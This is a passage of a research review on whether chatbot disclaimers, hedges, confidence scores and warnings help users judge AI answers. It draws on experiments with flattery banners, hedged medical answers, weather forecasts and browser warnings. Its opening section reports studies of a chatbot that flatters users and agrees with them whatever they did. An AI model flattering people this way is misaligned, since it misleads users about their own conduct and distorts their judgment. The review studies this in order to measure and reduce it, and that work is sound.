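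| Flattery warning | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | 0.17 | undecided |
| Flattery and harm | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) | 0.09 | no meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly rule out a benefit the researchers would have considered meaningful. There is fairly good evidence that the longer warning has no meaningful benefit for willingness to repair, but neither flattery warning has been shown to be useless for self-judgment.

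The contrast between perception and influence is also weaker than the significance results suggest, because the estimated effects are nearly the same. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and feelings of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which were not. Combining the two warnings, with about 650 people in each group, gives an effect on self-judgment of roughly −0.09, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.01. This interval is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one on trust.

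It is also unclear how large the effect would have been if the warning had worked perfectly. Suppose Nadia goes into the chat 70% sure that she was right to leave a friend off a guest list, and the chatbot agrees with her. If she understands that it would have agreed whatever she had done, she should still be 70% sure after the chat. To find out how far people's ratings should fall, the researchers would have needed ratings from before the chat or a group that talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter them, but all their participants talked to the flattering one.

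The study's measures don't include a comprehension question either. Some people must have read the flattery warnings, since opinions of the chatbot changed, but the study can't show at which step the warnings failed for the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings of being understood and cared for, which the banners left unchanged; this would be a failure to act on the warning. They also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them, which would be a failure to apply the warning.

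Two extra questions could help separate these explanations. The researchers could ask participants what it means when this chatbot tells someone they did nothing wrong, and then whether the chatbot had flattered the participant in the conversation they just had. People who got the first question right and answered "no" to the second would have understood the warning without applying it to themselves. If people got both right and still felt vindicated, a clearer banner probably wouldn't help them.

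None of the banners told people what to do, such as to ask the chatbot to argue the other person's side. Wogalter and colleagues include an instruction among the four parts of a good warning, so a banner with an instruction would be worth testing.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that people developed when they discussed politics with a sycophantic AI.

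### Disclaimers against tone, and a short lesson

In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (2024), Metzger and colleagues tested the effects of both a disclaimer and a chatbot's conversational style in an online study with 594 people and a mock-up of a chatbot. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot might give faulty information had no detectable effect on their trust, but an authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes to the subject of the conversation afterwards.

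This is plausible because people read a disclaimer once but encounter the chatbot's tone in every sentence. The result may also mean that a company can undo the effect of its own disclaimer by making the chatbot sound more authoritative. But the study measured trust and attitudes, which don't show whether people would have caught a wrong answer.

In *The Transparency Trap*, adding persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" and "millions of people" to short advisory texts didn't raise trust, which averaged 3.90 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.97 without them. The participants were mostly highly educated and may have recognized the phrases as a sales pitch. The texts about AI had a disclaimer that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete, while those about medicine said only that they weren't medical advice. Participants rated the influence of the two kinds of disclaimer almost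 identically (3.24 and 3.23).

A lesson might change what people do when a one-sentence disclaimer doesn't. Puppart and Aru tested one in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They gave some students in their last year of high school a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

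Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The lesson didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more correct recommendations.

Students could hardly have learned from the lesson which recommendations to reject, because a student who knows that ChatGPT sometimes gets maths wrong still has to solve the puzzle to know whether its answer is right.

### Stating how often a system is right

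A developer can give readers more information by stating how accurate the system is. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied such statements in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They told people how accurate a model had been in tests, then let them see how accurate it was in use. They measured trust by people's ratings and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

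Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people later observed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments suggest observed accuracy often matters more.

People are right to revise their views based on what they see if they can recognize errors, but with a chatbot they often can't. If the woman with the bad back takes six tablets and feels fine, she may count the answer as correct even if her limit was four. After a few months she could have seen many apparently correct answers, and they would outweigh any figure on a help page.

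Like the lesson about ChatGPT, an accuracy figure for the whole system also doesn't tell people which answers are wrong.

### Learning where the errors are

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A person who knows this boundary can accept the AI's correct recommendations and override its wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, people worked with a simulated AI and had to learn from experience when it made mistakes.

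Three things affected how well people learned. The first was how simple the boundary was. "It gets children's doses wrong" is easier to learn than "it gets the dose wrong if the child is under six and the medicine is a liquid, or if the parent gives the weight in pounds". The second was whether the AI always failed on the wrong side of the boundary or only some of the time. The third was how many features each case had, because more features give people more possible explanations for an error.

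This means people can work better with a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict. It also suggests that a language model's weaknesses will be hard to describe. A chatbot may get a child's dose right, then get it wrong after a small change in the wording of the question, so any short description of where it fails will be approximate.

A developer can tell people where an AI system does well and where it fails, instead of leaving them to find out. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions told people how well the AI did on particular groups of cases.

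The descriptions could make people's final decisions more accurate by helping them notice when the AI had failed and by leading them to rely on it more where it was accurate. A general disclaimer can't achieve the second effect, since it gives people no reason to trust one answer more than another.

### A weakness that users couldn't see

In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues tested a different kind of description by showing 418 UK adults the output of an AI that looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Each person judged 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best 10% of estimators won a £1.50 bonus.

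Before starting, people received one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had both. The fifth had both kinds of example and explained, as a weakness, that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's result a lot, even though the mole was the same.

People told about the weakness seem to have taken it in. They averaged 3.99 on a five-point check of whether the introduction had registered, compared with 3.40 for the others. But the effect on their judgments was small and inconsistent. Their ratings of individual cases differed significantly from those of people who had seen no examples, but their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the AI did not, once the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences.

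Even the significant difference may not be due to the description of the weakness, because the comparison group was given neither the description nor any examples. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw both kinds of example but wasn't told about the weakness, and that difference wasn't significant.

The description was specific, but people couldn't use it because they saw only one photograph of each mole and couldn't tell whether a slightly rotated copy would have produced a different result. They could have trusted all 15 predictions a little less, as with a general disclaimer, but they didn't know which ones to doubt. Only the reliability score gave any indication of that, and all participants saw it.

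Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introduction did. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's accuracy, and the introduction added only about 3%.

Much of that 31% could arise even if people noticed nothing. If everyone always rated their trust at 70%, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it is 90% accurate. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody reacted to it. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, which is a better guide to how much people noticed.

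People's judgments also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since the researchers never told them which predictions were right. Most people who ask a chatbot about a mole aren't told whether its answer was right either.

### General and specific statements

Andrews reports that, in research on advertising and packaging, people understand specific information better than general advice such as "read the label" or "consult your doctor". They also understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones, and Andrews warns against lengthening a disclosure to make it specific. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes. Check important info." is short enough but hardly specific, while the longer flattery banner is specific but has 30 words.

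People can also need help interpreting specific information. Few shoppers know whether 14 grams of fat per serving is a lot, so in some experiments researchers added that the FDA considered the amount high. This reduced shoppers' misconceptions about foods they already thought of as unhealthy, such as margarine. For soup, which people tend to see as healthy, the effect of a similar statement about salt depended on how much shoppers knew about nutrition. If a statement says that a chatbot is wrong about 5% of medicine doses, people may likewise need to be told whether that is high, especially if they already think of the chatbot as reliable.

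An invented example shows how much a specific statement could help. A chatbot gets 4 of 80 questions about adults' doses wrong and 12 of 20 questions about children's doses wrong. The user loses 1 point for checking an answer and 5 points for acting on a wrong one, so an answer is worth checking if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

| What the user knows | What she checks | Wrong answers she acts on | Total cost |
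|---|---|---|---|
| 16 answers in 100 are wrong | nothing | 16 | 80 |
| 5% of adults' doses and 60% of children's are wrong | all 20 children's doses | 4 | 40 |
| The same, but she recognizes only half the questions about children | 10 children's doses | 10 | 60 |

If she knows only that the chatbot "can make mistakes", she has to guess the rate. She will check nothing and lose 80 points if her guess is below 20%, or check everything and lose 100 if it is above 20%. With the specific statement she loses 40, half as many as with the better of these options. Half of that advantage disappears if she often fails to notice that the statement applies, for instance because she asks about "a 20-kilo patient" and doesn't think of the word "child".

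A specific statement can also do harm. Suppose a wrong dose loses the user 50 points instead of 5. She should now check every dose, losing 100 points in total. A user who has read only a vague disclaimer might well do that out of caution. But a user who has read that the chatbot is bad at children's doses may assume that adults' doses are safe. She would then check only the 20 children's doses and act on 4 wrong answers, losing 220 points. The question about Lena's landlord was meant to detect this mistake, and a similar question is worth asking whenever a statement names particular weaknesses.

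The experiments so far don't settle whether general or specific statements work better, because they rarely compare both versions of the same warning. Ibrahim and colleagues' general banner said only that the chatbot was AI, so it didn't warn about flattery even vaguely. Cain and Moore did compare vague and specific warnings about the same bias, but with very few people. The best evidence for specific statements comes from Cabrera and colleagues, whose participants classified reviews and pictures rather than asking a chatbot their own questions.

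A fairer comparison would give three randomly assigned groups the same chatbot answers. One group would see no statement, another would read that the chatbot can make mistakes, and the third would read that it often gets children's doses wrong. The answers would need to include right and wrong ones about both children and adults. The general warning can only make people warier of every answer. The specific warning should make them reject more wrong answers about children without making them reject more right answers about adults. If it also made them accept more wrong answers about adults, they would be assuming that the chatbot's only weakness is children's doses.

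The experimenter should then give people a few new questions and ask which ones the statement covers. Someone who accepts a wrong dose for "a 20-kilo patient" may have forgotten the statement, disbelieved it or not realized that the patient was a child. Only the last mistake would make them misclassify the question, and the developer could fix it by adding "or anyone under 40 kilos" to the statement.

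## Experiments with uncertainty attached to single answers

A user who has read that a chatbot is unreliable on children's doses still has to recognize when that warning applies to her question. She doesn't have to do this if the answer comes with a hedge or confidence score. Attaching uncertainty to each answer also makes understanding easier to test, because researchers can vary the caveat from one answer to the next and see whether users' decisions change with it.

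### Salting the roads

Psychologists tested this with weather forecasts before chatbots were common. The main finding of Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) is their paper's title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014) describes such an experiment in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

The players were 304 students, each in charge of keeping a town's roads free of ice for 120 winter days. Every day they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. Not salting was free unless the temperature fell to freezing, which cost the player $6,000. At the end, players received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000.

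The best strategy in this game is to salt only when the chance of freezing is above about 17% ($1,000 ÷ $6,000), where the two options break even. Not salting costs $600 on average at a 10% chance of freezing and $1,200 at 20%, so the player should salt only in the second case.

One group of players saw only the temperature. LeClerc gave two other groups the chance of freezing as well, either as a percentage ("20% chance") or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group got advice from a "Decision Support Aid", which recommended salting whenever the chance was 17% or more. The temperature fell to freezing about as often as the probabilities implied.

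| Forecast | Average daily loss compared with the best strategy | Trust in the forecast (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| With a frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

Players who saw either kind of probability did significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. They salted on 16% of the days when they shouldn't have and 77% of the days when they should have, compared with 26% and 70% for the temperature-only group. To separate the days this way, players must have understood something about the probability.

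The players' choices don't show that they fully understood the probabilities. Among players who reported using a cut-off, the average was about 31%, or 27 days in 100, when the best cut-off was 17%. Only two of the 155 players given probabilities mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. A player who waits for 31% before salting may know exactly what 31% means but get the arithmetic wrong, or she may enjoy a gamble. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a tester could by also asking players how often it freezes on days like this.

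The advice was perfect but didn't detectably help. The cut-off was so low that the aid usually recommended salting, and on most of those nights there was no freeze. Players may have seen a long run of false alarms. A chatbot that says "check this answer" without saying how doubtful the answer is could have the same problem.

The figures for losses, trust and days salted come only from the 150 players who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who first saw forecasts with twice the error, the four groups didn't differ detectably, even after the forecasts improved. An otherwise useful caveat may therefore not help people whom the system has already disappointed.

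The same design would work for a chatbot. If a user loses 1 point for checking an answer and 6 points for acting on a wrong one, she should check whenever an accurate confidence score is below 83%. A user who checks answers marked 60% and accepts those marked 95% has used the score.

### Hedges on medical answers

Most experiments with chatbots use what psychologists call the judge-advisor design, rather than giving people a number and having them choose an action, as in the road-salting task. A person (the judge) reads a question, sees an answer from the AI (the advisor), and submits a final answer. The researchers vary the advice, for example by adding a hedge, and compare how often people adopt it. In some versions, such as Schemmer and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, the judge also answers before seeing the advice.

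Kim and colleagues used the version without a first answer in their experiment with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. They took the AI's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the four wrong ones were a real product's mistakes. For 92 people, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another 94, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The other 218 saw either answers without hedges or no AI answers. Everyone could use any source.

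| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answers that were correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. People without AI did at least as well as anyone else, which isn't surprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong. They reported using an internet search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers.

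Kim and colleagues also did an exploratory analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates convert directly into overreliance and underreliance:

| Answers that people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
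| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 17% |

An impersonal hedge reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points but increased underreliance by 12 points. People seem to have treated this hedge largely as a reason to reject the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A first-person hedge reduced overreliance by 8 points and increased underreliance by 3 points.

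Much of the first-person group's overall advantage was on answers without a hedge. That group accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of all of them. Within the first-person group, final answers were correct 74% of the time without a hedge and 76% with one, which is not a significant difference. All these estimates are based on only four right and four wrong answers.

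Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people in the hedged groups something close to a comprehension question: when and why did they think the system expressed uncertainty? A majority, 102, said it couldn't answer the question well, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

Most people interpreted the hedges in a sensible way, but they were wrong because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. On average, people "somewhat agreed" that they understood what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong, though nobody could have learned from the hedges when an answer might be wrong.

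### What random hedges can't show

Placing hedges at random isolates the effect of their wording. But a randomly placed hedge carries no information about whether the answer is correct, so the experiment can't measure how much people would gain from hedges on the answers more likely to be wrong.

The estimates do allow a rough guess, which assumes that people would react to each type of answer as they did in the impersonal group. If every wrong answer had a hedge and no right answer did, about 71% of their final answers would be correct. With hedges only on the right answers, the figure would be 58%. The gap could be wider in practice, because people who discovered that the hedges were reliable would probably pay them more attention.

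The AI's error rate matters as well. The effect of adding a hedge to an answer is:

change in accuracy = share of answers that are wrong × fall in overreliance − share that are right × rise in underreliance

Applied to Kim and colleagues' estimates, this gives the following changes, in percentage points:

| | Half of the answers wrong | One answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | +2.7 | −1.9 |
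| Impersonal hedge | +1.8 | −9.0 |

A hedge that helps slightly when half of an AI's answers are wrong does harm when most of them are right. On these figures, a first-person hedge helps only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal one only above about 43%. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a better system, which may not be true. Still, when half of the answers in an experiment are wrong, almost anything that makes people more suspicious will improve the results.

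### One score, reasoning steps or single words

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely helps. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a degree, answered eight difficult medical questions from the database Kim and colleagues used. The AI, GPT-4o mini, was again right on four and wrong on four.

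A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. A quarter saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. Another quarter saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the main claim linked to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The rest saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
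|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Clicked a link | 56% | no significant change | 32% | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no significant change | 25% | no significant change |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Marking single words made people agree with the AI significantly more often. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for right answers and by between six and eleven for wrong ones, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates is used. This reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, so accuracy stayed about the same.

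Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading gave people "local reassurance". Perhaps a reader who sees two red words in a paragraph concludes that the other sixty are reliable. That would be a mistake, because a model can assign a very high probability to "tablets" as the next word even when the number before it is wrong.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement but reduced checking. One participant in that group saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The scores had become a substitute for checking other sources, although the same model produced both the scores and the answer.

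Precision may not have caused these differences. The three displays also looked different and used different methods, with the model stating its own confidence for the bar and the diagram but not for the shading. The diagram also laid out counterarguments, which could reduce the urge to search even without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level needs its own method in real products. That makes the results relevant to designers, but measuring what readers understood would require a diagram without scores for comparison.

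The certainty scores may also have been poor, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct the model's overconfidence. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers, and another participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". The agreement figures would look the same whether people ignored a score because it seemed wrong or because they didn't understand it.

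### The same words from a different system

Readers' reactions to a phrase also depend on what else the system has said. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Players saw a question and the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". The reply left out the city, so players could judge it only by its wording. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

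The 25 players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements ("The answer is") about 90% of the time, so people apparently treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. A chatbot that rarely hedges would therefore seem certain of most of its answers, whatever the banner above them says.

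Zhou and colleagues then had three new groups of 25 players play 50 rounds each. Players saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after every decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one group, the right answers were always worded confidently and the wrong ones doubtfully. In the other two, five of the first 20 answers broke this rule.

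| Marvin's first 20 answers | Good decisions in the rounds with misleading answers | Good decisions in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident but wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Five doubtful but right | 66% | 98% |

Players whose Marvin never broke the rule made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole game. Players who saw needless doubt caught up once it stopped, but those who saw false confidence didn't, even after the same number of reliable rounds. The players who saw false confidence also began to rely on answers worded with doubt slightly more often (9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first study), so bad experiences with confident wording seem to have made the meaning of doubtful wording less clear to them.

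These scores overstate how well ordinary users do. The researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of players to remove careless ones, which may also have excluded some who tried but were confused. Players also received feedback after every question, which few chatbot users do.

A second paper by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, *Rel-A.I* (2024), used a similar game to compare reactions to identical phrases in different settings, with 50 people in each of three experiments. In one experiment, two agents shared 20 moderately confident replies, such as "I believe it's". The first agent's other ten replies were highly confident, and the second's were doubtful. People relied on the moderate replies significantly less when they came from the confident agent.

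People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation, even though the agent expressed the same confidence. A comprehension test that presents "I believe it's" by itself may therefore give results that don't hold in a particular product, or even across two subjects in the same product.

The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an agent's replies. This made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only about 1.7% on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who found the agent more competent and people who found it less so. Greetings didn't cause all of that difference. Some people may have been more inclined both to rely on the agent and to rate it highly.

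### Whether people check

Measuring only whether people agree with the chatbot misses one of the best responses to a caveat, which is to check the answer. If the woman with the bad back reads "probably six", looks at the leaflet and finds that six is right, she will give the same final answer as someone who accepted it without checking. Researchers therefore also need to record whether people check.

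Self-reports are a weak way to measure whether people check an AI's answers. In the first-person group of Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the answers without a hedge, a significant difference. Yet they didn't click the AI's links detectably more often when an answer had a hedge. Both could be true, because the researchers logged clicks but couldn't see searches in another window. Villavicencio and colleagues addressed this by building a search panel into the page and logging its use.

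More checking isn't always better. What counts is whether people check the wrong answers and whether they then find the mistake:

share of errors caught = share of wrong answers checked × share of those checks that reveal the error

If people check 40% of wrong answers and half of the checks succeed, they catch 20% of the errors. A caveat that raises checking to 60% would raise the share of errors caught to only 30%. With difficult medical questions, many checks fail. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the answers wrong. Failed checks may explain why the reasoning diagram sharply reduced link-clicking but barely changed accuracy.

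The people with the diagram at least chose their searches well. They ran searches on about a third of the wrong answers and only about 15% of the right ones. People who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Mei and colleagues measured a similar skill by giving 18 people a limited budget for checking long AI answers. Their tool, which ranks doubtful passages and suggests what to do about each, helped people use that budget better than plain confidence markings did.

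Another way to encourage checking is to put a button beside the answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a question of a supposed health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either chatty or more mechanical. One group could not verify the answer. A second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could go on, and a fourth could click it if they wished.

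McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click a verification button did so. Trust fell only among those who used the button, not among people shown an icon, the closest thing in the study to an ordinary disclaimer. People also found the chattier assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd.

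The people who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the button. The group that had to click provides better evidence because people were randomly assigned to it. But the button gave people the result of a check, so their lower trust afterward is weak evidence of how well they understand a caveat. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so the results would have looked just as encouraging if the button had made people doubt good answers too.

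### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on almost every point. Nearly everyone avoided relying on Marvin's answers when they were worded doubtfully, but people in Kim and colleagues' experiment still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. Accuracy improved in three of the four experiments.

| Experiment | How informative the caveats were | What people could do instead of accepting |
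|---|---|---|
| LeClerc | Accurate probabilities | Pay for salt |
| Zhou and colleagues, reliable Marvin | Doubt on every wrong answer and no right one | Look it up later, at no cost |
| Kim and colleagues | None, since hedges were random | Search, or answer unaided |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | The model's own scores, often overconfident | Search, or answer unaided |

The differences in the last column probably explain much of the gap between Marvin and the medical answers. Players could set aside a doubtful answer about a capital city with one click and lose nothing. The medical participants had to submit a yes or a no, so if they rejected the AI's answer, they had to find a better one. They had also read a paragraph of plausible explanation, while players in the first trivia study saw only a few words. Both groups may have understood "I'm not sure" in the same way but acted on it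 differently.

The quality of the caveats helps explain the differences in accuracy. People did better with accurate probabilities and with hedges that marked the errors, but not reliably better with a model's uncorrected scores. Accuracy rose even with Kim and colleagues' random, uninformative hedges, because half of the answers were wrong and general wariness was enough to raise it. Payment may also have affected the results, since LeClerc's players earned more for better decisions, whereas Kim and colleagues paid everyone $5.

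First-person hedges reduced agreement but a score for the whole answer didn't, which is harder to explain because both experiments used difficult yes-or-no medical questions and made half of the AI's answers wrong. Participants may have found it easier to overlook a red bar beside the text than a sentence that begins "I'm not sure". The participants also differed. Without any caveat, Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 67% of the wrong answers in 2023, while Villavicencio and colleagues' more educated group accepted only about half. Many in the more educated group said they already knew AI makes mistakes, so there was less overreliance for a caveat to reduce.

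The two results may be compatible. With 48 people per group, the published intervals imply that a score for the whole answer could have changed agreement by between about −8 and +5 percentage points. That range includes the six-point fall that Kim and colleagues found with first-person hedges.

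## Evidence from products in use

The people in these experiments knew they were in a study, and most saw only a few caveats. People using a chatbot at home may never look at the caveat, or may have seen it so often that they no longer notice it. Records from products in use can reveal both problems. The best records concern software licences and browser warnings, but a chatbot company could collect similar ones.

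### Who opens the small print

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 companies and found that only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read no more than a small part.

The data came from households that had agreed to let a research company record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. In a 2009 version of the paper, which covered 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues left out sites that made customers accept the licence at checkout, so they counted only people who chose to open it. Visitors opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, although an average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read.

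Surveys produce higher estimates of how many people read these contracts than browsing records do. In one survey that Bakos and colleagues cite, about 80% of 182 undergraduates said they didn't read them, and many of the rest said they skimmed them. Even if only one student in ten really skimmed, that would be more than fifty times the rate in the browsing records.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making the link to a software licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read the licence were equally likely to buy the software no matter how one-sided its terms were.

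A chatbot company could count visits to its help page in the same way. It would learn less about a banner, because users don't have to open it, so the log is the same whether or not they read it.

### Millions of browser warnings

A full-page browser warning blocks a website until the user responds, so the browser can record every decision. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analysed 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Some were for sites that spread harmful software (malware) or steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that a connection was private. SSL warnings are often false alarms, caused by badly configured websites.

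| Warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

For five of the six warning types, users heeded most warnings. Users heeded warnings less often in earlier laboratory studies, where 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, for instance by making them feel safe. So a paid study can also make a warning look less effective than it is.

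Design explains only part of the large difference between the two SSL warnings. Chrome didn't let users click through on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered users' decisions, so it didn't repeat warnings they had clicked through. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox shows her two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome shows her ten and records 90%, although she has behaved identically. A chatbot company that counted ignored caveats per answer would similarly give its heaviest users more weight.

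Randomly assigning designs within one browser avoids these problems. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports a test of six designs on 130,754 warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, attributes a third to a half of the difference between the browsers to design.

Felt and colleagues then wrote a simpler warning, headed "Your connection is not private", and tested comprehension and behaviour separately. They asked survey respondents whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email (the correct answer) or give the computer malware. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing.

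For the live experiment, they randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions:

| Version | Warnings that users obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new text made little or no difference to behaviour. If each warning counts as an independent observation, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.8 to +3.2 points. The new design raised obedience by 26 points without giving users any more information about the danger. It had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Some users may not have found the link, though the researchers saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre.

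A chatbot company could use the same trick to get more people to check sources. That might be useful, but the extra clicks wouldn't be evidence of understanding. The company should also put anything important in the caveat itself, since users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the Chrome SSL warnings in Akhawe and Felt's data.

### The hundredth warning

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks to study habituation. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each installation listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told students to refuse any app that could do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. Every student had to pass a quiz on these four permissions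 before starting.

One group always saw the same design of warning. The other saw a design that kept changing, for example in its colour or animation.

| Risky apps refused | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 87% | 55% |
| Changing design | 87% | 76% |

The students still remembered which permissions were risky. When the experiment ended, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They would probably have done well on a comprehension test on the last day, even though the first group was installing nearly half of the risky apps by then.

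Students may also have stopped believing the warnings, because they installed risky apps and nothing bad happened. Disbelief alone doesn't easily explain why the second group did better, though, because changing a warning's colour gives no new information about the danger. In a separate experiment using brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention to repeated warnings fell over five days but partly recovered between days.

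The students saw about 71 warnings each. Extending the researchers' statistical model to the hundredth warning gives a refusal rate of about 35% for a typical student who always sees the same design and has already seen a warning that day. Nobody tested whether the decline continues that far. A chatbot user who asks five questions a day gets her hundredth answer in 20 days, but most experiments on AI caveats measure responses closer to the first day.

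Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who are used to ordinary notifications respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduces the effect. After years of cookie notices, people may therefore ignore a chatbot's banner the first time they see it. They will probably habituate more slowly to hedges that appear only on doubtful answers.

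### Counting disclaimers in medical answers

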